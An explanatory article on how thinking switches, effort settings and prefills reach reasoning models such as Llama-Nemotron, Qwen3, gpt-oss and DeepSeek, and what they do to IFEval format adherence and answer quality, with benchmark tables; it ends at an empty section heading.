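# System prompts and thinking-mode switches in reasoning models: what instructions to think harder do to format adherence and answer quality

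## How a request to think reaches the model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made this type of model popular in 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and published an account of how to train such a model. Reasoning models are now ordinary products. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, comes in three sizes, each with roughly five or six settings for how much it reasons (Raschka, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, 2026).

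People can ask a model for more or less reasoning through a setting, through a line in a system prompt that the end user never sees, or by typing "think hard" into the question. These requests reach the model in different ways, so a finding about one may not hold for another. A *thinking switch* is a phrase, tag or setting that a developer trained the model to recognise as turning its reasoning on or off. A *plain request to think* is an ordinary sentence, such as "think carefully before responding", that developers did not give a fixed meaning in training.

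### One stream of text

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks stored as numbers. A chat is also such a sequence, as Hugging Face explains in *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run openly published models. The *chat template* is the rule that joins separate messages and settings into the single text the model reads. It inserts markers to show where each message begins and whether it belongs to the user, the assistant (the model) or the system. The system message, or *system prompt*, comes first and holds instructions, usually from the developer of an application. At the end, the template adds the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Without it, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

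Markers differ from model to model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, for example, use different markers even though they are built on the same base model. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes such models perform drastically worse.

The reply is also a single stream. The clearest example is gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download. OpenAI (2025) documented the models' message format, Harmony, down to the token. Every message the model writes has a header that names a channel. The *analysis* channel carries the *reasoning trace*, the text of the intermediate reasoning. The *final* channel carries the *final answer*, the part meant for the user. A third channel, *commentary*, is mostly for calls to the developer's own tools.

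In OpenAI's example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" and the model outputs 36 tokens. The trace takes up 18 of them and consists of the restated question, the words "Simple arithmetic" and a statement that the model will answer. The answer, "2 + 2 = 4.", takes up eight, and the remaining ten are markers and header words. The trace and the answer use the same token vocabulary, so token number 17 stands for the digit 2 in both. A parser, a small program that looks for the markers, then separates the trace from the answer, and most products show the user only the answer.

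The programmer Armin Ronacher concludes that traces "really are just text" and that the model keeps scratch work out of the answer by following a convention it learned. His *What Is Reasoning* (2026) describes older models that, with thinking disabled, wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool and sent the output to a device that discards it. *Mode leakage* is the appearance of reasoning in the visible answer when thinking is switched off.

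Researchers can often find out how long a closed model's reasoning trace is but can't read the trace itself. According to *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the company provides either a summary of the trace or nothing, but bills for the full trace and reports how many tokens it took.

### Five routes, and one that bypasses the model

The first route is a phrase in the system prompt that the model has been trained to respond to. NVIDIA built its Llama-Nemotron models from Meta's Llama models and trained them to respond to "detailed thinking on" and "detailed thinking off". *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) explains that not every question benefits from long reasoning, and that this switch lets one model handle both the questions that do and those that don't. A single set of weights that can answer with or without a reasoning trace is called a *hybrid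 model*. NVIDIA requires the phrase to be in the first message of the conversation. Even within the Llama-Nemotron family, the phrase varies. Version 1.5 of the 49-billion-parameter model reasons by default, and a developer turns that off with "/no_think". The start-up Deep Cogito chose the sentence "Enable deep thinking subroutine." for its Cogito models, and it goes before the developer's other instructions.

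Cogito also accepts a *template setting*, in which the developer passes enable_thinking=True to the chat template instead of writing an instruction. Commercial services offer similar settings, which vary widely. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), "reasoning enabled" covers several different interventions: a "high" thinking level for Gemini 3 Pro, a *thinking budget* (a limit on the length of the trace) of 8,192 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, "medium" effort for GPT-5, an on-off flag for Grok, and enable_thinking for models the researchers ran themselves. The researchers also asked for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt for tasks where they wanted it.

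A *prefill* is text that the application writes at the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. According to Ronacher, DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek models, turns thinking on by writing the marker that opens a trace and turns it off by writing the marker that closes one. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, supplied a whole dummy trace, with the single sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." between the two markers. They also used inserted text to enforce thinking budgets. If the model was still reasoning at the limit, their software wrote the closing marker followed by "Final Answer:", and the model had to finish from there.

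A prefill can also back up a written instruction. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) gave most of its models a long system prompt about exploring and reassessing ideas, then ended the text with the marker that opens a trace. Llama-3.1-8B could not follow the instruction, so its prompt left out both the system prompt and the marker and ended with "Let's think step by step."

Developers commonly prefill the first characters of a JSON object so that the reply comes out as JSON. Hugging Face notes that on a reasoning model, prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block before the model has written anything. The developer has then switched thinking off, perhaps without meaning to, and any change in quality could come from the JSON format or from the lack of thinking.

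The fourth route is an *effort level*, a graded setting such as low, medium or high. In gpt-oss, this setting is a line of text. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the models to respond to keywords such as "Reasoning: low", and a higher level produces a longer trace on average. The line belongs in Harmony's system message, which OpenAI reserves for the model's identity, dates, effort and tools. The instructions that other developers call the system prompt go in a separate "developer" message, and OpenAI documents the effort keyword only for the system message.

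Developers set Claude's effort level in a separate field of the request, but Anthropic states that the value is "rendered into the prompt", and its demonstration supports this. A service can store its computation for text it has processed and reuse it when the next request begins with the same text. In the demonstration, a second request at the same effort level as the first reused 3,546 stored tokens, while a third request, at low effort, reused none. This would be expected if changing the effort level altered the text near its beginning.

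An effort level guides how much a model thinks but does not set a fixed amount. In the experiments for *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased outputs, gpt-oss-120b's traces averaged 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low. The median at low effort was zero, so at least half the replies had no trace. Anthropic does not guarantee a trace at any level, and it calibrates the scale separately for each model, so "high" on one Claude model is not the same amount as "high" on another. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort also governs how many files the model opens and how much it verifies. A better result at high effort may therefore come as much from extra checking as from a longer trace.

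A prompt can also simply ask the model to think. Anthropic suggests "Think carefully before responding." for the system prompt and "Please think hard before responding." for the end of a user's message. To discourage thinking, it suggests "Answer directly without deliberating." It warns that results can depend on the exact wording. In its tests, the discouraging sentence did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

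This route can be hard to distinguish from the previous one. DwarfStar's maximum effort setting for DeepSeek is an English paragraph in the system prompt that demands thoroughness with "no shortcuts permitted". Whether such a paragraph is a switch or a plain request depends on how DeepSeek trained the model to respond to it, which we can't tell from the wording alone.

Sometimes software acts on the user's words before the model reads them. In *Claude Code* (April 2025), Willison searched the source code of Anthropic's programming assistant of the same name and found a list of phrases that it looked for in each message. The word "ultrathink" produced a figure of 31,999 tokens, "think hard" 10,000 and plain "think" 4,000, apparently as thinking budgets. The program matched words regardless of their meaning, so "I think the bug is in the parser" would also have triggered the 4,000-token figure.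 The product has since changed. Anthropic's *Model configuration* says that "ultrathink" now adds an instruction and can raise the effort level, while "think hard" passes through as ordinary text. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that uses phrases like "think hard about this" in choosing which model will answer, so a user who compares GPT-5 with and without the phrase may be comparing two models.

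### One question under four requests

The table shows the model's input in four cases for the question "What is 17 × 24? Reply with the number alone." The markers are described in words.

| Style of request | Text before the question | Text after the question | What the model can write next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | A system message: "detailed thinking on" | The marker that opens the reply | The start of a trace, if the switch works |
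| Cogito | A system message: "Enable deep thinking subroutine.", then a blank line and any other instructions | The marker that opens the reply | The start of a trace, if the switch works |
| Empty thinking block | Nothing about thinking | The marker that opens the reply, then the markers that open and close a trace with nothing (or a dummy sentence) between them | The answer, or reasoning written as part of the answer |
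| gpt-oss | A system message with the model's identity, dates, the line "Reasoning: low" and the list of channels | The marker that opens the reply | A channel name, either analysis or final |

The Nemotron, Cogito and gpt-oss lines come well before the point where the model starts to write, and they work only to the extent that the model was trained to follow them. The empty block comes right at that point. It is the most forceful of the four because it leaves the model no trace to write in, but the model can still reason in the answer itself. Gpt-oss also differs because the application doesn't open a trace. The model chooses its own channel, and at low effort it may go straight to the final one.

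### Three results that can come apart

Suppose the model now writes a long trace and replies "The answer is 408." The arithmetic is right, but the reply breaks the rule to give only the number. A reply of "398" would follow the rule but be incorrect. An evaluation therefore needs separate measurements of whether the model reasoned more, whether its answer improved and whether the answer followed the format rules.

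Researchers usually measure the amount of reasoning by the length of the trace, or by whether there is one. This misses reasoning that has moved outside the trace, so a model with thinking switched off may still have reasoned. The dummy trace of Ma and colleagues cut token use by a factor of two to five on most of their tests, but made no significant difference on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that openly available hybrid models still used the vocabulary of reflection in their no-think mode.

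Measuring answer quality requires a known right answer or a judge, but a program that counts words or looks for commas can often check *format adherence*, meaning obedience to stated rules of form. Stating a rule in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it. OpenAI cautions that a JSON schema in the developer message influences gpt-oss's output but does not guarantee a match, and that guaranteeing one requires extra software to constrain the output as the model writes it. More thinking can also break a format by using up the output cap. On Claude, the thinking trace counts toward the cap on total output, and Anthropic warns that a cap sized for replies without thinking is often too small once the model starts to think. If the cap cuts off a JSON object partway through, the object is invalid even if the model was following the format rule.

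Most studies of format adherence use the IFEval benchmark. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wrote 541 prompts containing 25 types of rule that a program can check, such as a word count, a fixed number of bullet points, an exact closing phrase, all lower case, valid JSON and no commas. They attached one to three random rules to each base prompt, used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the phrasing, then edited the prompts by hand. IFEval does not measure whether an answer is true or useful. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words, and a reply within that limit would pass even if it named the wrong builder, because the program only counts the words.

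It yields two main scores. Let prompt $i$ carry $m_i$ rules, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the reply obeys rule $j$ and 0 if it does not. Over $N = 541$ prompts,

$$\text{prompt-level} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\prod_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{instruction-level} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} s_{ij}}{\sum_{i} m_i}.$$

The prompt-level score is the percentage of prompts for which the reply obeys every rule, and the instruction-level score is the percentage of all rules obeyed. A model that obeys two of three rules on one prompt and the only rule on another scores 50% per prompt and 75% per instruction. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.89% per prompt and 83.57% per instruction. Each prompt changes the prompt-level score by about 0.18 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two runs is a net change of five or six prompts.

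Both scores have a strict and a loose version. The loose version also accepts a reply if it passes after the program strips out bold or italic marks, the first line, the last line, or some combination. Zhou and colleagues wanted to forgive openings such as "Sure, here it is:", and they accept that an over-long reply can meet a word limit once it has lost a line. The choice of version matters for thinking switches because an answer with a single line of leaked reasoning at the top could fail the strict check and pass the loose one.

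### Why the same weights matter

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the two also differ in their training. The main model Ma and colleagues tested was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen-32B on DeepSeek-R1's output. They compared it with Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but no such training. The reasoning model clearly beat the ordinary one on two sets of competition mathematics problems and on LiveCodeBench, even when the dummy trace had closed its thinking block. Part of the gap between the two models must therefore come from the training rather than the trace.

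A *same-weights comparison* removes that difference by running one model twice, with thinking on and with thinking off. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) did this on IFEval with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. The prompts were identical, and only the signal in the chat template changed. Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so random sampling could not account for a difference. He passed only the final answer, without the trace, to the official checker. This was essential because commas in the trace would otherwise break a no-commas rule that the answer had followed.

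Even this design isolates the effect of the switch only if the experimenter changes nothing else, and following the developer's recommended settings can violate that condition. NVIDIA recommends a temperature of 0.6 with Nemotron's thinking on and 0 with it off. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, so an experimenter who follows both recommendations changes the sampling along with the thinking. The "off" condition also shows only how a hybrid model behaves without a trace, which may differ from how the model would have behaved if its developer had never trained it to reason.

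## Developers' reports on training a thinking switch

Before training, there is no particular reason to expect a language model to write a reasoning trace after reading "detailed thinking on". Developers usually turn such a phrase into a switch in two steps. They first fine-tune the model on example conversations, some with traces and some without, each containing the matching phrase. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a program or another model scores them. One of the fullest public accounts is NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron*, which covers three models: Nano (8 billion parameters), Super (49 billion) and Ultra (253 billion).

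### How the phrase acquires its meaning

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that the tokens of an example reply become more probable, given the text before them. For a switch phrase $s$, a user's prompt $x$ and an example reply $y$ of $T$ tokens, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t}).$$

NVIDIA built pairs of examples with the same prompt $x$ but a different phrase and reply. The reply is a reasoning trace followed by an answer after "detailed thinking on", and an answer alone after "detailed thinking off". Because the prompts are identical, the model can only use the phrase to predict whether a trace comes next. If NVIDIA had attached traces only to hard problems, the model could have learned to rely on difficulty and ignore the phrase.

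The "on" replies come from DeepSeek-R1. For mathematics, NVIDIA collected problems from an online forum, had R1 solve each one 16 times and threw out solutions that missed the expected answer. The "off" replies come from ordinary chat models such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The phrase therefore determines which model the new model imitates, as well as whether it reasons before answering. If R1 and Llama differ in tone, layout or how closely they follow format rules, the new model learns those differences too, and a gap between its two modes may come from them rather than from the thinking.

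The data are also lopsided, with about 29 million "off" examples and 3.9 million "on" examples out of 33 million. Science has 708,920 "on" examples and no "off" examples, so the model had to apply what it learned about "off" in other subjects to science. Instruction-following examples make up 0.17% of the total.

NVIDIA trained Super and Ultra on a mix of reasoning and "off" examples. It trained Nano on reasoning examples alone first, which prevented failures such as repetitive replies, and added the "off" examples in a second stage.

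Reinforcement learning came next. As Raschka explains, the recipe published with DeepSeek-R1 rewards a correct final answer and the right layout, but does not score the content of the trace. NVIDIA applied this kind of training for reasoning only to Ultra. It rewarded the model for matching the reference answer and for obeying the switch. Under "on", the thinking had to sit between the markers that open and close a trace, and under "off", the reply had to contain no such markers. The "off" check covered only the markers, so a reply that worked through the whole problem in its visible answer would pass. NVIDIA instead gave Nano finer control through a round of preference training (training on better and worse replies) that mixed both modes.

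NVIDIA then briefly trained Super and Ultra on format rules with reinforcement learning. It wrote synthetic prompts with one to ten instructions each and scored the replies with a checker similar to IFEval's.

### Llama-Nemotron's scores in both modes

The table gives the scores NVIDIA reported for the finished models, in percent. AIME is an American school mathematics contest with 30 problems a year, MATH500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. The IFEval figures are strict instruction-level scores, and Nano's AIME 2025 score covers only the first 15 problems.

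| Benchmark | Nano, on | Nano, off | Super, on | Super, off | Ultra, on | Ultra, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 61.3 | 3.0 | 67.5 | 16.7 | 80.8 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 16.7 | 72.5 | 16.7 |
| MATH500 | 95.4 | 36.6 | 96.6 | 74.0 | 97.0 | 80.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 54.1 | 39.4 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 56.6 |
| BFCL V2 Live | 63.9 | 63.6 | 73.7 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
| IFEval | 79.3 | 82.1 | 89.2 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

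Turning thinking on raises scores on the two AIME contests by more than 40 points for every model. The gain on MATH500 is 59 points for Nano, 23 for Super and 17 for Ultra, and the gains on science questions are between 15 and 19 points. Scores for following format rules barely change for the two larger models, while Nano's drops by almost three points.

Training affected format adherence much more than the switch setting did. NVIDIA built Super from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scores 92.1 on IFEval. After fine-tuning on the reasoning data, Super scored 81.9 with thinking on and 83.0 with it off. The score fell about as much without a reasoning trace as with one, so the trace can't be the main cause. Further training on format rules then brought both modes back to about 89. NVIDIA also found a trade-off between IFEval and Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model judges replies to open-ended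 requests. Training for one tended to lower the other, so NVIDIA merged the weights of different versions of Super as a compromise.

NVIDIA had trained its models on the type of rule that IFEval measures, so the final scores are weak evidence of how well the models follow unfamiliar rules, such as a company's house style.

After fine-tuning, Ultra scored 46.7 on AIME 2024 with thinking off, but the finished model scored only 20.0, even though its score with thinking on rose. NVIDIA does not explain this odd drop. Perhaps the earlier version still worked through problems in its visible answers and later training removed the habit. But the drop may also be noise, since it amounts to only eight problems, the "off" score on AIME 2025 did not change, and NVIDIA warns that AIME scores vary a good deal between runs. NVIDIA also chose which version of each model to keep by its results on some of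 the reasoning benchmarks, which probably inflates the scores with thinking on.

### Qwen3's fusion stage

Alibaba's Qwen team worked in the opposite order, building a reasoning model first and then teaching it to answer without reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four training stages for the largest models. The first was fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, and the second was reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The third, *thinking mode fusion*, added the switch. The fourth was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task.

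Fusion is supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples. The team had the stage-two model write the thinking examples and kept only those that passed the team's checks, to protect the reasoning the model had already learned. The non-thinking examples cover a broad range of tasks, including code, translation, role-play and instruction following. Each has the tag /no_think in the user's message or the system prompt, and its reply begins with an empty thinking block. Thinking examples have the tag /think, except for some that have no tag, which makes thinking the default. In longer conversations, the team inserted both tags at random and trained the model to obey the most recent one.

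The empty block gives developers a second way to turn thinking off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the template setting enable_thinking=False writes the block into the start of the reply. Qwen3 was trained on many examples of that block and learned to answer directly after it. Ma and colleagues inserted a similar-looking dummy trace into a DeepSeek model that had not been trained on it, so the two methods may have different effects.

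As a side effect, fusion also let Qwen3 answer from unfinished reasoning. Software can stop the model's trace at any length and insert a sentence stating that time is short and the model must answer now. The team did not train this ability directly and attributes it to the model having learned both modes.

The team measured the switch with ThinkFollow, an in-house test made of conversations with randomly inserted /think and /no_think tags. Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 after fusion and 98.9 after the final stage, which rewarded the model for following the tags. The team concludes that the final stage ensures accurate switching. That holds for these two tags in conversations like those the model was trained on. The next section covers tests of the switch under other conditions by researchers outside Alibaba.

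The report also shows how each stage affected Qwen3-32B's other scores. LengthCtrl, another in-house test, consists of creative writing tasks with a target length.

| Test | After stage 2, thinking | After fusion, thinking | After fusion, non-thinking | After stage 4, thinking | After stage 4, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 28.5 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 65.7 | 31.3 |
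| GPQA-Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 50.4 | 68.4 | 54.6 |
| IFEval (strict, prompt-level) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| LengthCtrl | 62.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 | 73.5 | 87.3 |

After fusion, scores fell by 1.9 points on AIME 2024 and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench, and they fell slightly further on both after the last stage. The team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and it accepted the loss in exchange for versatility. If so, adding a second mode did not cause the drop. The report doesn't include a control model trained on the same general tasks without a switch, which would be needed to settle the question.

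With thinking on, Qwen3-32B does slightly better on IFEval but almost 14 points worse on a test of hitting a target length. All eight Qwen3 models score higher on IFEval with thinking on, by 0.2 points for the largest model and up to 4.7 for the smallest. Two of the three Llama-Nemotron models score lower. The two developers' scores aren't directly comparable, because Qwen scores whole prompts and NVIDIA scores individual rules, but the opposite results suggest that the effect depends on how a developer trained the two modes.

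Thinking also lowered scores on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, by 1.7 to 5.0 points for all six models the team tested. The team guesses that the thinking trace interferes with tasks that need retrieval but no reasoning.

Qwen3's six smaller models learned from the large ones by *distillation*, in which a student model imitates a teacher, instead of going through the four stages. The team first fine-tuned each student on replies that the teachers had written in both modes. Then the student wrote its own replies in one mode or the other, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. A model can thus learn the switch by imitating another model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, distillation gave better results on mathematics and code than reinforcement learning did, with about a tenth of the computation.

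### Why Qwen split the modes, then joined them again

The Qwen team soon dropped the hybrid design, and in July 2025 it replaced its largest Qwen3 model with two separate models, Instruct and Thinking. Nebius (2025), a cloud company that hosts the models, quotes the team's announcement that, after talking with users, it had decided to "stop using hybrid thinking mode" and train the two kinds of model separately to improve quality. Willison noted that the new Instruct model had no /no_think toggle because it could not produce a reasoning trace.

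*From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, an essay whose author was on the Qwen team at the time, gives a fuller explanation. The author found the data harder to get right than making one set of weights and one chat template support both modes, because the modes have conflicting aims. Customers who use a model for rewriting, labelling or data extraction want short, direct, correctly formatted replies at low cost. Training for hard problems rewards a model for spending more tokens and exploring alternatives. If developers mix the data for the two modes carelessly, the thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become less crisp and less reliable. The author concedes that the team "did not get everything right" in balancing the two modes.

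There was a commercial reason as well. Many customers still wanted cheap, high-volume processing and had little use for a merged model.

This is a credible first-hand account, but it contains no measurements. Willison reported that the new Instruct model scored well above its predecessor on Qwen's own benchmarks. However, its training had also been revised, so we can't tell from the improvement how much the hybrid design had hurt performance.

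Other companies were instead combining the two modes in one model. The essay lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as examples from 2025. Qwen has since returned to the combined design. DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 2B*, a copy of Qwen's card for a small 2026 model, states that Qwen3.5 supports both modes and that the 2B version answers directly by default. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.5 Highlights* republishes a card for another Qwen3.5 model, which thinks by default. Parasail's *Qwen3.5 Notes* explain how to turn thinking off in the 35B version with the template setting enable_thinking. Anyone who compares two sizes of Qwen3.5 at their default settings may therefore be comparing a model that thinks with one that doesn't.

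### Switches written as instructions

"Detailed thinking on" and /no_think are almost codes. Nous Research instead used written-out instructions as the switch for *DeepHermes 3*, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. Its system prompt starts "You are a deep thinking AI" and invites extremely long chains of thought. It instructs the model to deliberate with itself, put its internal monologue between thinking markers and then give its solution.

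This prompt describes the behaviour it is supposed to trigger, so a capable model with no special training might follow part of it, as it would any other instruction. The prompt therefore falls somewhere between a thinking switch and a plain request to think. Running the same prompt on Meta's original Llama model would help separate the effect of the training from the effect of the wording.

Nous Research kept the method for its next family, Hermes 4, and tells customers that its hybrid models need a set system prompt before they will reason. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning on 3.5 million reasoning examples and 1.6 million others, the reverse of NVIDIA's proportions. The reasoning examples were also five times as long on average. To train format adherence, the team generated many replies to IFEval-style rules and kept the ones that passed.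 It also set tasks in which a program checked JSON output against a schema. Like NVIDIA's models, Hermes 4 was therefore trained on the kind of rule that IFEval tests.

The Hermes team also had to teach its model when to stop thinking, which a switch alone does not do. In 60% of its LiveCodeBench replies, the 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4 reached the limit of 40,960 tokens without closing its reasoning trace. Teknium and colleagues collected traces that the model had written, inserted the closing marker at 30,000 tokens and fine-tuned the model again. They computed the loss only on the closing marker and the marker that ends the reply, so the model learned to stop at that point without changing its style of reasoning. Unfinished traces fell to 0.1%, and the LiveCodeBench score rose from 28.6 to 42.5, so many of the earlier failures had evidently been replies that never reached an answer.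 The AIME 2025 score slipped from 48.7 to 46.8.

Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 preview* card for the 8B model gives a shorter switch, "Enable deep thinking subroutine.", and recommends no stronger wording. The card names the general training method, iterated distillation and amplification, but doesn't explain how the model learned to respond to the sentence or report how reliably it does so.

Vast.ai, a company that rents out computing hardware, recommends a stronger wording in its guide *Running Deep Cogito on Vast.ai* (2025). For more consistent results with the 8B model, it suggests adding "YOU MUST USE THE THINKING SUBROUTINE", and it says that emphasis and repetition can make a large difference. The guide gives no success rates, so this is only one company's experience, but it suggests that the official sentence sometimes failed to start a trace. A well-trained switch shouldn't need capital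 letters, so if they do help, the model is probably treating the sentence partly as an ordinary instruction.

The guide also shows answers in both modes to a request to explain large language models. The direct answer is three paragraphs of prose. The answer after thinking is longer, with five numbered headings and bullet points. A single example proves little, but it shows that an answer's layout can change when thinking is turned on, even when nobody asked for a different layout.

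### DeepSeek's changing instructions

DeepSeek initially advised developers to avoid system prompts with R1 and put their instructions in the user's message. It also recommended starting every reply with the marker that opens a reasoning trace, because R1 sometimes skipped its reasoning. R1 was not a hybrid model, so it had no thinking mode to select. This prefill was meant to ensure that it reasoned as it had been trained to.

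Later, DeepSeek put plain-English instructions about effort in the prompt. The paragraph that DwarfStar uses for the highest setting contains an instruction to use "absolute maximum" effort. Developers who use DeepSeek's own service don't have to write that paragraph. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* guide, they turn thinking on or off with one setting and choose low, high or max effort with another. Thinking is on by default, at high effort.

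A model may run at a different effort level from the one a developer requests. In the guide's 2026 version, a request for low effort on V4-Pro produced high effort, though DeepSeek planned to revise this in August. A request for "xhigh" produced max effort on V4-Pro but only high on the smaller V4-Flash. An experiment that compared low with high on V4-Pro before the change would have found no effect, because both requests led to the same setting.

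### Training graded effort

An effort level extends the same method from two labels to several. In fine-tuning, a developer can pair "low" with short traces and "high" with long ones. In reinforcement learning, the reward itself can depend on the label. A simple reward of this kind would be

$$R = c - \lambda_e n,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is the length of the trace in tokens, and $\lambda_e$ is a price per token that depends on the effort level $e$.

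Suppose a model solves a type of problem 60% of the time with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 80% of the time with 8,000. If the low-effort setting subtracts 0.00005 from the reward for each token, the average reward is 0.50 for the short trace and 0.40 for the long one, so training favours the short trace. If the high-effort setting subtracts only 0.00001 per token, the averages are 0.58 and 0.72, and training favours the long trace. Because the effort level is part of the prompt, one set of weights can learn to produce short traces at low effort and long ones at high effort.

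Developers have published much less about this than about on-off switches. For example, OpenAI states that it trained gpt-oss to respond to its effort keywords but does not describe the data or reward it used. The formula above illustrates the principle and is not known to be any company's method.

A trained effort level also differs from a thinking budget because a model trained for low effort can plan for a short trace from the start. When software cuts off a Qwen3 trace, the model has been reasoning as if it had more room and must answer from what it has produced so far. According to the essay by the former Qwen team member, the team originally wanted Qwen3 to have graded effort levels and to adjust its own thinking to each prompt. The team instead released an on-off switch with a budget.

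### Settings that change along with the switch

In most of these reports, the two modes differ in more than whether the model thinks. In the table below, *top-p* limits the choice of each token to the most probable candidates whose probabilities add up to p. A *presence penalty* makes the model less likely to reuse a token that has already appeared, and a repetition penalty does much the same.

| Model | Settings with thinking on | Settings with thinking off |
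|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron, in NVIDIA's tests | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | Temperature 0 |
| Qwen3, in the Qwen team's tests | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95; presence penalty of 1.5 on two writing tests only | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8; presence penalty of 1.5 throughout |
| Cogito 3B, as recommended | Repetition penalty of 1.1 | No special setting |
| DeepSeek's service | Temperature, top-p and presence penalty have no effect | The restriction does not apply |

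The recommendation for the smallest Cogito model comes from Deep Cogito's *cogito v1 preview llama 3B* card. DeepSeek's restriction is easy to miss because the service accepts a temperature setting in thinking mode without an error message but ignores it. If a researcher sets the temperature to 0 in both modes to hold it constant, the setting takes effect only in non-thinking mode.

Qwen's presence penalty, which discourages repeated tokens, could make some IFEval rules harder to follow, such as those that require using a keyword several times or writing a fixed number of bullet points. On IFEval, Qwen applied the penalty only with thinking off, so it may account for part of Qwen3's small lead with thinking on.

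On LiveCodeBench, the Qwen team changed the prompt as well as the mode. The standard prompt includes an instruction to return only the program. The team kept that instruction for non-thinking mode but removed it for thinking mode so that the model could think more freely. Some of the gap between Qwen3-32B's scores of 65.7 with thinking and 31.3 without may therefore come from the prompt change.

The wording of the switch, by contrast, hardly varied. ThinkFollow uses only the two tags from training. NVIDIA reports how accurate its models were under each phrase, but not how often they followed it or what happens if a developer writes "think in detail" instead. Vast.ai came closest to testing different wording by using capital letters, but it reported no numbers.

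## Experiments on whether reasoning obeys the instruction

Qwen3-32B's near-perfect score on ThinkFollow doesn't rule out mode leakage. Researchers outside Alibaba have since found a good deal of reasoning in the answers themselves.

### Reasoning in no-think answers

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* ran Qwen3-8B on three benchmarks with thinking on and off, and counted words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", across all the responses. The table gives the scores in percent and the average length in tokens.

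| Benchmark | Score, on | Score, off | Length, on | Length, off | Reflection words, on | Reflection words, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.8 | 82.9 | 4,384 | 958 | 83,703 | 646 |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 24.0 | 11,395 | 4,062 | 12,184 | 184 |
| GPQA | 59.1 | 47.9 | 7,451 | 1,365 | 66,152 | 616 |

Switching thinking off cut the AIME score from 63% to 24% and the response length from about 11,400 tokens to about 4,060. That is still several pages of text for a problem whose answer is a whole number below 1,000.

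The no-think responses were 18% to 36% as long as the thinking ones but contained only about 1% as many reflection words. Most of the leaked text is therefore plain step-by-step working, with almost none of the doubts and changes of direction common in thinking traces.

The researchers then asked another model, gpt-oss-20b, to judge whether each response contained reasoning. For three sizes of Qwen3, it found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the no-think answers. The prompts may partly explain this result, since the paper's example prompt for an AIME problem starts by asking the model to reason step by step. A model without a thinking mode would also write out its working if asked to, but the paper doesn't report how the judge classified such a model's answers.

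The researchers compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode. Qwen2.5 averaged 1,729 tokens on AIME and wrote no reflection words on any of the three benchmarks. The researchers treat Qwen3-8B's extra length as a sign of leakage, but Qwen2.5 is an older, slightly smaller model with different training, and it solved only 6.7% of the AIME problems. Qwen3-8B may write more partly because it learned to give fuller solutions. The reflection words are better evidence of leakage, since writing "wait" mid-answer most likely comes from training on reasoning traces.

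### Matched training runs

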